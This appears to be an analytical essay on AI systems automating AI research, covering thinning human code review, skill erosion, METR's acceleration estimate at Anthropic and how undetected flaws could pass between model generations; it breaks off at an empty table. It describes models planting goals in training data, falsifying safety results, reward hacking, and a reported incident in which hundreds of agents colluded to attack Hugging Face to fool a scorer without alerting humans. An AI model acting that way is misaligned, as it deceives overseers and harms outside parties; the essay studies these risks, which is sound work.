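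In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand lines of code they reviewed. By June 2026, they wrote 1.8 on changes without detected AI use and 1.4 on changes with it. Bodkin and colleagues see this decline as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. They have some reason to treat comments as meaningful, because in earlier research they cite, participation in code review predicted how many defects appeared after release.

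The fall in comments per line is less dramatic than it looks, because most of it comes from changes getting longer. The monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.45 to 1.1. Longer changes need more reading, so reviewers probably were giving each line less attention. But the line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody needs to read closely, and it is hard to say how much of the growth comes from them.

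Other research on open-source projects is mixed on whether people examine AI-written changes less carefully than human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects merge agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, perhaps because they are smaller in scope, but that pull requests from four out of five agents drew more comments than human ones. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that projects closed most pull requests made by a person with AI help without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code submitted 67.5% of these, and reviewers approved their work faster and with less scrutiny than core members' work.

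Comparing AI-written changes with human ones may be the wrong test, because an overloaded reviewer has less time for every change, whoever wrote it. That would explain why comments also became rarer on changes with no sign of AI. Undetected AI use in those changes would also explain the drop, and the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### More than anyone can read

Code review only covers work that someone proposes to keep. AI research also produces failed experiments, logs and pages of reasoning, and Lermen estimates how much automated researchers would write in total. He assumes that each agent produces about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At that rate, 10,000 agents would write about 10 million tokens a second, or close to a trillion a day. A thousand human researchers reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would read 600 million words a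 week, or a little under 100 million a day. Lermen therefore puts the ratio of what the agents write to what people can read at about ten thousand to one.

He then assumes the number of agents grows in line with the world's AI computing capacity, which has been doubling every seven months. At that rate, the ratio would be about a million to one after four years.

His inputs are uncertain, but even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, people cannot read everything the agents produce. They may not need to, since no research director reads everything her staff write, let alone everything they think. If only one token in a hundred mattered for supervision, the agents would still produce a hundred times more relevant text than the researchers could read. If one in ten thousand mattered, the researchers could just about read it, provided that they did nothing else and someone had already picked it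 out for them. The estimate shows that people will have to rely on summaries, samples or alarms. Whether supervision can work that way depends on who or what chooses the small part that people see.

### Losing the skill to check

So far we have treated the reviewer's ability as constant. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation erodes the skills people need to supervise it. Bodkin and colleagues cite her for the point that automated systems can become harder to oversee as people's abilities decline. When a machine takes over the routine work, operators are left to watch it and step in when needed. Without that work to keep them in practice, their skills fade. But they have to step in for the situations the machine cannot handle, which demand more skill than the routine work did. A more reliable machine gives them even less practice because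 they step in less often.

In AI development, the problem could take years to show. Today's senior engineers learned by writing and fixing code themselves, and they can draw on that experience even if they now write very little. New colleagues who have always worked with agents may never gain that experience.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how AI help affects learning. In the study, 52 programmers attempted two tasks that required an unfamiliar Python library, with a limit of 35 minutes and instructions to work as fast as they could. A randomly chosen half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write a complete correct solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts, all of which a reviewer needs to be able to do.

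The paper reports that the group with AI scored 17% lower. The Decoder reads the averages from the paper's chart as around 50% with AI and 65% without, so the 17% is probably a difference in percentage points. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred if AI made no difference. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which was not statistically significant.

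How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and identified six patterns of use. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns where participants stayed mentally engaged, for example by asking for explanations or asking only conceptual questions, and from 24% to 39% in the other three. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the high scorers may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

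The experiment is good evidence that relying on AI can stop people from learning something new. It is weaker evidence for Bainbridge's claim, because it lasted about an hour and nobody had an established skill to lose. More than half the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although InfoQ (2026) describes them as mostly junior engineers. An experienced researcher joining an unfamiliar project is in much the same position as the participants, and frontier research changes quickly enough that this happens often.

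There is also evidence that AI helps people extend their skills and that they can use it without losing their grasp of the work. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports on a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, 36.9% of whom described taking on work that had been beyond their reach, and some learned new skills. The survey relied on developers' own accounts and asked what AI had made possible, which invites positive answers. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers who later took over code written with AI help did not find it any harder to maintain.

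People under pressure may not keep up with checking the work. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the participants who handed over all the coding saved some time but learned little about the library. A company that rewards output is therefore likely to encourage handing over the coding completely, the habit that most damages understanding. The engineers who doubled their silent approvals were working towards a target that counted only merged pull requests.

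### A minimum level of understanding

The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "cognitive debt" for what builds up when AI speeds up development so much that people no longer have a reliable mental picture of their own software. Willison (2026) reports Geoffrey Litt's suggestion that people need to understand the code well enough to keep taking part in the work. Without that understanding, an engineer can't warn an agent that its plan will break something elsewhere and can only ask it whether the plan is safe.

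Lin et al. (2026) make a more formal proposal in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*. They define the Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the minimum level of human understanding below which oversight becomes empty. Its three components are people's capacity to verify what AI produces, ways of working with AI that preserve comprehension, and institutions that support both. Their proposed remedy includes periodic checks in which people must show their understanding without AI help, an idea that Bodkin and colleagues develop into comprehension audits.

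Supervision could plausibly decline abruptly. Someone who understands most of a system can usually tell which part she does not understand and ask about it. If she understands much less, she no longer knows what to ask, so she cannot fill the gaps in her knowledge. But this argument is based on how people learn, and no experiment has found such a threshold in AI development. Supervision might just as well get worse gradually, in which case any minimum a company set for it would be a judgement about acceptable risk.

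In the illustrative calculation, skill matters little for ordinary review once volume is high. If the reviewers of 8,000 changes became half as good at catching flaws, 7.86 flaws would slip through each week instead of 7.72. Knowing which changes to review helped much more, reducing the number to 5.2. If people lose that knowledge, they lose their best way of coping with volume, so the two parts of premise 2 reinforce each other.

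### What researchers say about their own work

Bodkin and colleagues collect remarks from people inside the frontier companies who have begun to describe this loss. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote that he barely looks at raw code, and that researchers are becoming less able and less willing to take "true ownership" of work that the models drive. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the pseudonym roon, said that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the Astra model to read what another has produced. He called this recent, adding that "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". An unnamed Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

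These remarks are testimony from three people out of the thousands who work at these companies, and Bodkin and colleagues chose them to support a proposal. Selsam's comes from a personal statement in which he was arguing a case about AI risk. None of the three gives a figure for how much code people used to read, and an engineer who stops reading code may still understand its design well. But the three speakers work where the research happens, and they are admitting something that reflects poorly on themselves and their employers, which makes their remarks more credible.

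Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, similarly warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" because they cannot check agents' work in time.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how often people have to intervene in an agent's work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that these figures do not distinguish an engineer who steps in because she has understood the code from one who has only seen the program crash and told the agent to try again.

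## How much of the research AI does, and how much faster it goes

Whether people fall behind also depends on how much of the research AI does without them and how fast the research moves. Autonomy is the extent to which AI decides on and carries out the steps of a piece of work. Speed is how quickly models improve. Researchers measure changes in speed with an acceleration factor, the current rate of progress divided by an earlier rate.

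Autonomy and speed can rise separately. An engineer who asks an AI for help at every step may finish in half the time and still make every decision herself. An agent may carry out a whole project alone but still have to wait three months for a training run. An increase in either could make premise 2 true, but evidence of one is only weak evidence of the other.

### How much AI does on its own

Companies most often report the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic put its share at over 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By September it was over 90%, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing, as summarised by Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The share of code is a poor measure of autonomy, because a line counts as Claude's whether an engineer specified the design in detail or typed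 one vague sentence. It is also now so close to 100% that it would barely reflect any further change.

Anthropic's rating of its research work is more informative. In August 2026 the company placed 26% of that work at level 4, where AI leads and a person supervises, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make these ratings. To tell whether AI led a project or only collaborated on it, the rating model has to judge who made the decisions, and it could easily miss a conversation in which two researchers settled the approach before anyone opened a terminal. Such an error would make Claude look more autonomous than it is. If the company rated both months in the same way, the February figure would be affected too, so the rise is more trustworthy than the 26% figure itself.

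Surveying staff has worked no better. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and cited an internal survey about use of the model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and considered the survey very weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and objected that the report overlooked the chance that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. METR agreed that the risk from this model was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests.

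By Anthropic's next risk report, in August, its tests had also become less useful. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company's best task-based evaluations had saturated, meaning that the models scored too high for the results to distinguish between them. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The agents might have failed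 many of these tasks if left alone. This is moderately reassuring about supervision, since people were still watching closely enough to step in.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on less well-defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but they suggest that agents can build what an experiment needs and still not reliably answer its research question. They also show why human expertise still matters, because a company whose staff no longer knew the subject as well as those authors might have accepted both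 results.

### From more code to faster research

Anthropic has also reported that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the figure implies. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and applied several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone more than double what a researcher gets done. He stresses that others at METR disagree.

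A simple version of the reasoning shows how much depends on the value of a line. Suppose that coding makes up half of research, and that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work such as thinking and reading. One common formula is then

gain in research output = √(gain in useful code)

Eight times as much useful code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. If an AI-written line is worth only half as much as an old one, research grows by a factor of √4, or 2. If it is worth a quarter as much, the factor is √2, or about 1.4. A discount of that size is plausible because AI tends to write more code than a person would for the same purpose.

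If extra code cannot make up for any other work, the eightfold figure is hard to explain. A comment on Kwa's note points out that researchers who spent half their time on other necessary work could at most double their output of useful code by handing all the coding to AI. So either researchers have found ways to get by with much less of the other work, or much of the extra code has little value.

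According to Rai, the figure has since grown much larger, with each engineer contributing more than 45 times as much code per day in the three months to the end of September as in 2024. If Anthropic counted code the same way both times, the volume rose more than fivefold within a quarter, and no estimate of the company's research progress shows a similar rise. Even code of little value adds to the work of supervision, because somebody has to check it or decide that nobody needs to. If engineers shared the reviewing equally, each would now have to review as much code as 45 engineers wrote in 2024, up from about one engineer's output that year.

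The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with the model Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

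It is also unclear what people mean by such a number. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from an earlier model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a strict test. The gain is fourfold only if Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings. According to the post, Anthropic's AI is very unlikely to be worth that much.

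A wider survey by METR (2026) suggests that the wording of the question can change the answer a lot. Participants reported that AI made them three times as fast at the median, but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. For example, someone may use AI to make ten charts quickly when she would otherwise have made only the two that mattered. METR had doubts even about the lower figures, partly because its own staff gave low estimates.

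### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on speed comes from an investigation that METR conducted at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and staffing, along with test scores for unreleased models. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

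METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It compared how fast the scores of the company's models rose before and after October 2025. Scores have since risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the result quoted in The Indian Express. In one year, Anthropic made about as much progress on these tests as in the previous two.

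METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also used the interviews and other internal data to reach this judgement, and it stated a wider uncertainty than the statistical interval. Infobae reports that the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3.

METR then looked for the cause, and was confident that it was not faster growth in the company's training compute. It tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. In a podcast episode for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez describes some of the evidence that METR could publish. The scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, and researchers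 described finding promising directions by having Claude try many ideas at once. The timing is consistent with AI causing the acceleration but does not prove it, because several things changed at the company in late 2025.

The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of the research. If the earlier rate is 1 and the current rate is 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without that contribution, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.18 times the earlier rate, so the additional AI help makes it about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.18). The full effect of AI is somewhat larger, because the company's researchers already had some AI help in the earlier period.

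This speed came mostly from people using AI as an assistant. Anthropic told METR that fully autonomous contributions played a smaller part, although METR saw signs that they would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So a company can double its pace while people still make the main decisions. METR did not set out to measure whether those people understand the code behind their decisions.

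Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, and withholding the details also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. METR was free to publish its conclusions about risk. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The article also mentions disagreement within METR's team.

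### Objections to the estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same test scores differently. According to Rodriguez, he argues that Anthropic's model Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores of the company's models used to rise 10 points a year and rose 19 in the past year. If 5 of those points came from the jump, the underlying rate is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. Ord's own estimate is also about 1.4 times.

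Later models can help test this, because after a one-off jump, scores should climb at the old rate again from a higher starting point. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that a single step at Mythos fits the public models fairly well, but argues that it no longer fits once METR's data on unreleased models are added. This is a good reply, but it depends on a handful of models, three of which finished training only between July and October 2026. METR also had only restricted access to those models, so outsiders have to trust scores that the company supplied.

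Rodriguez also reports a different reply from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who says that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. He may be right, but readers cannot give much weight to evidence they cannot see. METR's change of mind is still some evidence for its conclusion, since its team, as Mowshowitz notes, had not expected a large acceleration before seeing the data. Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and now says he was seriously wrong.

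The estimate also depends on how one analyses the scores. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's methods, although Rodriguez adds that almost all of them gave a result near 2. Including models from other laboratories lowers it to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, which is easier than advancing the frontier because others have already shown what works. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

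Another problem is that most of the tests' tasks have clear answers, like a programming problem that a computer can mark. Companies can most easily train models on such tasks, so progress on messier research may be slower. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The cases that Kirgis and colleagues studied also suggest slower progress on messier work, since the agents did the engineering but failed where judgement was needed. But tests can also understate progress. METR points out that scores in mathematics have not risen much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

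The public evidence seems to best support a speedup factor between 1.4 and 2. Even Ord's figure lies within METR's stated range of 1.3 to 3, and a factor anywhere in that range would mean Anthropic is making faster progress on well-defined tasks than it was two years ago. Skeptics who expect frictions to hold back progress can still point out that the evidence covers only one company over one year.

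### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

If AI speeds up research, a better model arrives sooner and speeds up research again. Whether this feedback grows or fades depends on two opposing effects. Each year's worth of progress (measured at the old pace) makes AI more helpful, so research gets done faster by some factor g. It also uses up easy discoveries, so the next advance takes more research by some factor h. Then

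time for the next step = time for the last step × h ÷ g

At double the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months. If g is 1.5 and h is 1.2, the next step takes 4.8 months, the one after it 3.8, and the one after that 3.1. The steps keep getting shorter, and under the formula they would total no more than 30 months, however many there were. In reality, something would limit the speedup first, such as the length of training runs. If instead g is 1.2 and h is 1.32, each step takes 10% longer than the last, and after about seven more steps the company is back to its old pace.

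Both futures begin with the same doubling, so a single measurement of speed cannot show whether the feedback sustains itself. That depends on how the speed is changing, and there is much less evidence about that.

Published estimates of the speed-up have risen over a short time. Mowshowitz cites at least 1.5 times from the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, about 1.7 from the one for Haiku 5.5, and then 1.9 from METR. At least part of the rise comes from a difference in which models were counted, rather than from growth in the speed-up itself. METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

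METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data, and found no evidence of any that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, so skeptics who expect research to get harder cannot examine the part most relevant to their view.

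Forecasts of autonomy are even less reliable. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's ratings and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The trend covers only half a year, during which the figure rose from under 1% to 26%, and the first quarter of the work was presumably the easiest to hand over. Choosing what to study and knowing which results to trust may take much longer to automate. But anyone who predicted two years ago that AI-written code would progress slowly would have been badly wrong.

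Even a speed-up that fades would strain supervision while it lasted. Suppose a company makes a new model every year and spends three months examining each one before letting it help build the next. If the company starts making one every six months, the same examination takes up half the cycle. The company then has to accept the delay, put more people on the examination or cut it short.

### Anthropic's threshold and whether the company has met it

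Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, lists capability levels that would call for stronger safeguards. One level is reached when AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic clarified the definition of this level in April 2026, after readers found it unclear.

News reports disagree on whether Anthropic has crossed the line, largely because its own statements changed within days. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covers the August risk report. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the November documents, and Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* gives the dates of both filings.

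| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met the threshold |

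The last two statements are compatible because the system card, a document that describes a model and its tests, is about one model, while the filing of 10 November is about the company. Anthropic based the filing on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. Since 10 November 2026, Anthropic has therefore counted the threshold as met, as a judgement about where its research is heading.

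The August statement is harder to reconcile with METR's findings. Rodriguez contrasts the company's claim that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" with the 1.97 that METR obtained from Anthropic's private numbers. That figure is just under 2, but its interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could tell whether the company had crossed that threshold. Benzinga also describes the August claim as a comparison with research done without AI, while METR compared the company with its own past. On METR's central figures, the first comparison gives roughly 1.6 and the second 1.9, so Anthropic could have been right in August even if METR was right in November. Mowshowitz records that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless thought from reading the report and the policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

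Because the limit depends on such an uncertain number, the company has a lot of discretion over when to declare it reached. Anthropic declared it reached nine days before its shares were due to begin trading, when the news could have unsettled investors. METR had already published an outside estimate close to 2, which would have made a denial awkward.

The threshold is based on speed, so a company could lose supervision well before reaching it, or cross it with supervision intact. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic planned that by the time it reached the threshold, it would have security strong enough to stop the best-resourced hackers and would monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. That monitoring would help people supervise the work if they could make sense of the results. But the company tied the monitoring to the pace of progress, so it would not have been triggered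 if people stopped understanding the work while progress was slower.

In its 10 November filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pausing general release does not by itself stop internal deployment.

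## How an unnoticed flaw could grow into a catastrophe

Most flaws that people miss in AI development do little harm. A bug in a training script wastes computing power, or a model turns out slightly worse than it should have. Premise 3 of the advocates' argument is that some missed flaws can grow into a catastrophe. They describe three ways this could happen: a misaligned model could pass its flaw on to its successors, a dangerous capability could appear before anyone has tested for it, or a few people could misuse an automated laboratory that has no staff left to object.

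### A flaw that passes from model to model

For a flaw to become catastrophic by inheritance, every link in a chain has to hold:

1. A model in internal use has a flaw, such as a habit of cheating when a task is too hard.
2. The model helps to make its successor, for example by writing training data or marking the successor's answers.
3. The flaw affects this work in a way that gives the successor the same flaw or a worse one.
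4. Nobody finds and removes the flaw before the successor takes over the work.
5. After one or more such rounds, a model has the flaw along with enough ability and access to do damage that people cannot undo.

Today's models misbehave only rarely, but Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that such cases could add up from one generation to the next, becoming more common and harder to understand, and that people could eventually lose control. Alignment is among the things the company is least certain about in such a future, and it says people might not be able to build tools to show whether the problem was getting better or worse.

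*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model could deliberately bring about the third link. The paper followed a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. A misaligned model might plant its goals in synthetic training data, which AI produces to train other AI, or falsify the results of safety experiments. If a company uses one model to judge another, the judge might fail to report bad behaviour. All of this requires a model that already has its own aims and acts to conceal them.

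A flaw could also spread without any such aim. If a model that cheats writes practice tasks full of loopholes, its successor may learn to use them. Training can reinforce cheating even within a single model, as OpenAI found when it investigated its agents' attack on Hugging Face. During training, one agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made the model more likely to cheat again.

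### How long a flaw would survive

A simple model with invented numbers shows why the quality of each round of checks matters. Suppose that the checks on each generation have a probability d of catching a particular flaw, and that a flaw nobody catches always passes to the next generation. The chance that it survives n generations is then

(1 − d)^n

| Chance of catching the flaw in each generation | Survives 1 generation | Survives 2 | Survives 4 | Survives 8 |
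|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 49% | 24% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |

After one generation, the company with the weakest checks has missed nearly twice as many flaws as the company with the best ones. After four generations, about ten times as many of its flaws survive. A decline in supervision that looks modest over one generation could therefore matter much more over several.

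The model's least realistic assumption is that each generation's checks are independent of the last. Companies reuse their tests, so a flaw that they miss once will probably be missed again. Suppose a company's checks always catch half of all flaws and never catch the other half. The average d is still 0.5, but half of the flaws, rather than 6%, survive four generations, and the same half would survive forty. The formula also covers only one flaw. If ten separate flaws enter at the start and each has a 50% chance of being caught in each generation, there is a 48% chance that at least one remains after four.

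In other respects the model is too gloomy, because a missed flaw will not always reach the successor. Let m be the average number of flaws that each missed flaw causes in the next model. From one generation to the next, the number of flaws then changes by a factor of

m × (1 − d)

Flaws multiply if this factor is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. When d is 0.5, each missed flaw has to cause more than two others on average for flaws to multiply. When d is 0.1, an average of 1.2 is enough. If m is below 1, flaws die out even if nobody checks for them. Skeptics have some good reasons to expect a low m.

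Training tends to remove flaws that lower a model's performance. If a model puts bugs in its successor's code, the successor will score badly and the developers will want to know why. But this safeguard does not cover flaws that raise a model's score, such as cheating. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack, it found that agents tried to probe parts of the system outside their task more often as training went on. A habit that raised scores in training can also persist where it is useless. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI's scorer did not perform.

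Better-aligned models might also fix flaws in their successors. Anthropic suggests that models could turn out to be aligned and capable enough to find solutions people have not found, or wise enough to halt development if they find none. Such a model would bring m well below 1. But a company would need to know it had one before handing over the work, and if its staff could reliably tell, they would already have solved much of the problem.

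The strongest objection to the chain is that companies can retrain a model or go back to an earlier one. This works in any generation until people lose control, and OpenAI did something like it in July. By 23 July it had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down, and it had locked away the models. On 25 July it stopped training and running any models derived from the one in the attack, and on 29 July it shut down another version it had missed. But a company can only roll back fully if it knows which models a flaw has reached. If it discovers in the fourth generation a flaw that began in the first, rolling back means discarding most of its recent progress, so it may be tempted to patch the latest model instead and hope that works.

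A flaw that survives is not necessarily dangerous. A tendency to flatter users or write needlessly long code could persist for twenty generations without causing any deaths. The formula gives the chance that a flaw lasts, not the chance of the fifth link, which also requires a model powerful enough to do irreversible harm and people who have given it the access to do so.

### A capability nobody has tested for

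A model can be dangerous without having any flaw. Suppose it becomes able to help design a biological weapon and nobody has tested for that. The company will guard the model no more carefully than a harmless one, and a thief or a malicious employee could use that ability before anyone has prepared a defence.

Clymer and colleagues say there is an "adaptation lag" when safety measures and government action fall behind what AI can do. When they wrote, in April 2025, the American and British government institutes that test AI assessed models only before external release. The institutes had no way to track models that companies used internally, so a rapid advance inside a company could have taken both governments by surprise. In the paper's worst case, AI agents improve so much within about a year, with help from only a handful of people, that they could disrupt key government institutions or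 cause tens of millions of deaths. Clymer and colleagues stress that their ideas about how AI could improve this fast are speculative, and that it may never do so.

Suppose a company tests for a dangerous capability every six months. If the capability appears at a random time between tests, it goes undetected for three months on average. If progress then doubles in speed, the average delay is still three months, but the model improves twice as much in that time. The company would have to test twice as often to detect the capability after the same amount of improvement as before.

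This danger comes largely from speed, but supervision also helps reduce it, because people who know what has changed in a model can best guess which new abilities to look for. If nobody knows, the company can only run the tests it already has. However, abilities often improve gradually, so researchers may see a weak version of a dangerous ability before a strong one exists.

A thief could also keep improving a stolen model outside the company's supervision. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of powerful AI might strengthen defences against misuse and make it harder for a few people to accumulate power. They are unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more, but recommend caution until society has shown it can withstand an attack.

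### A laboratory with nobody left to refuse

An automated laboratory could also do great harm with models that work exactly as its leaders want. Today, the leaders of an AI company depend on researchers and engineers who can see what they are building and can argue, refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Anthropic expects that if AI development becomes substantially automated, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. It warns that people could use this productivity for harmful purposes, such as surveillance of whole populations.

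A director might want the next model to secretly steer its users' decisions in her favour. If people prepare the training data, run the training and test the result, she needs them to cooperate or fail to notice. If AI agents do all of this work, she needs only their obedience. The model then has to pass any tests by outsiders, governments and businesses have to come to depend on it, and she has to remain in charge long enough to use the influence this gives her.

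Suppose everyone who learns of the plan independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. If 50 people know, the chance that none of them exposes it is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If three people know, it is 86%. Real colleagues don't act independently, and a loyal or frightened team may stay silent together. But three people are still much easier to buy off or intimidate than fifty.

Automation can isolate staff even before a company cuts jobs, because they have less reason to ask each other for help. In Anthropic's essay, an employee recalls that colleagues used to rely on each other for small favours, each creating "a little mutual awareness". Asking Claude is faster and leaves no favour to return, but the employee sees each favour it replaces as a lost chance for people to work together. People who no longer help with each other's code are also less likely to come across something they should question.

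Agents might also refuse to take part in wrongdoing. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that some agents recognised the activity as unethical and declined to join, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that over 90% of the agents active on their shared message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Ajeya Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the agents she studied barely considered alerting a human, and decided against it whenever they did. Patel suggests that copies of one model reason alike in similar situations, so if one joins a conspiracy, most of the others probably will too. A thousand such agents would then give far fewer than a thousand independent chances of an objection. The attack is indirect evidence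 of how agents would respond to a corrupt director, since no human had ordered it.

For now this route is largely hypothetical. A director still answers to a board, investors and the law, and those outsiders could use AI to inspect the company more closely than they can today. Automation may also make each researcher more productive, which could for a time lead companies to hire more people. Everyone else's protection depends on having enough people outside the director's control who understand the work.

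### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident is a partial test of these routes. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, and had turned off some of its product safeguards to see the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Wijk and colleagues (two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist) spent six days in total investigating at OpenAI. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack.

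Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

People at OpenAI had several opportunities to recognise the problem earlier, according to the company's technical report:

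| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
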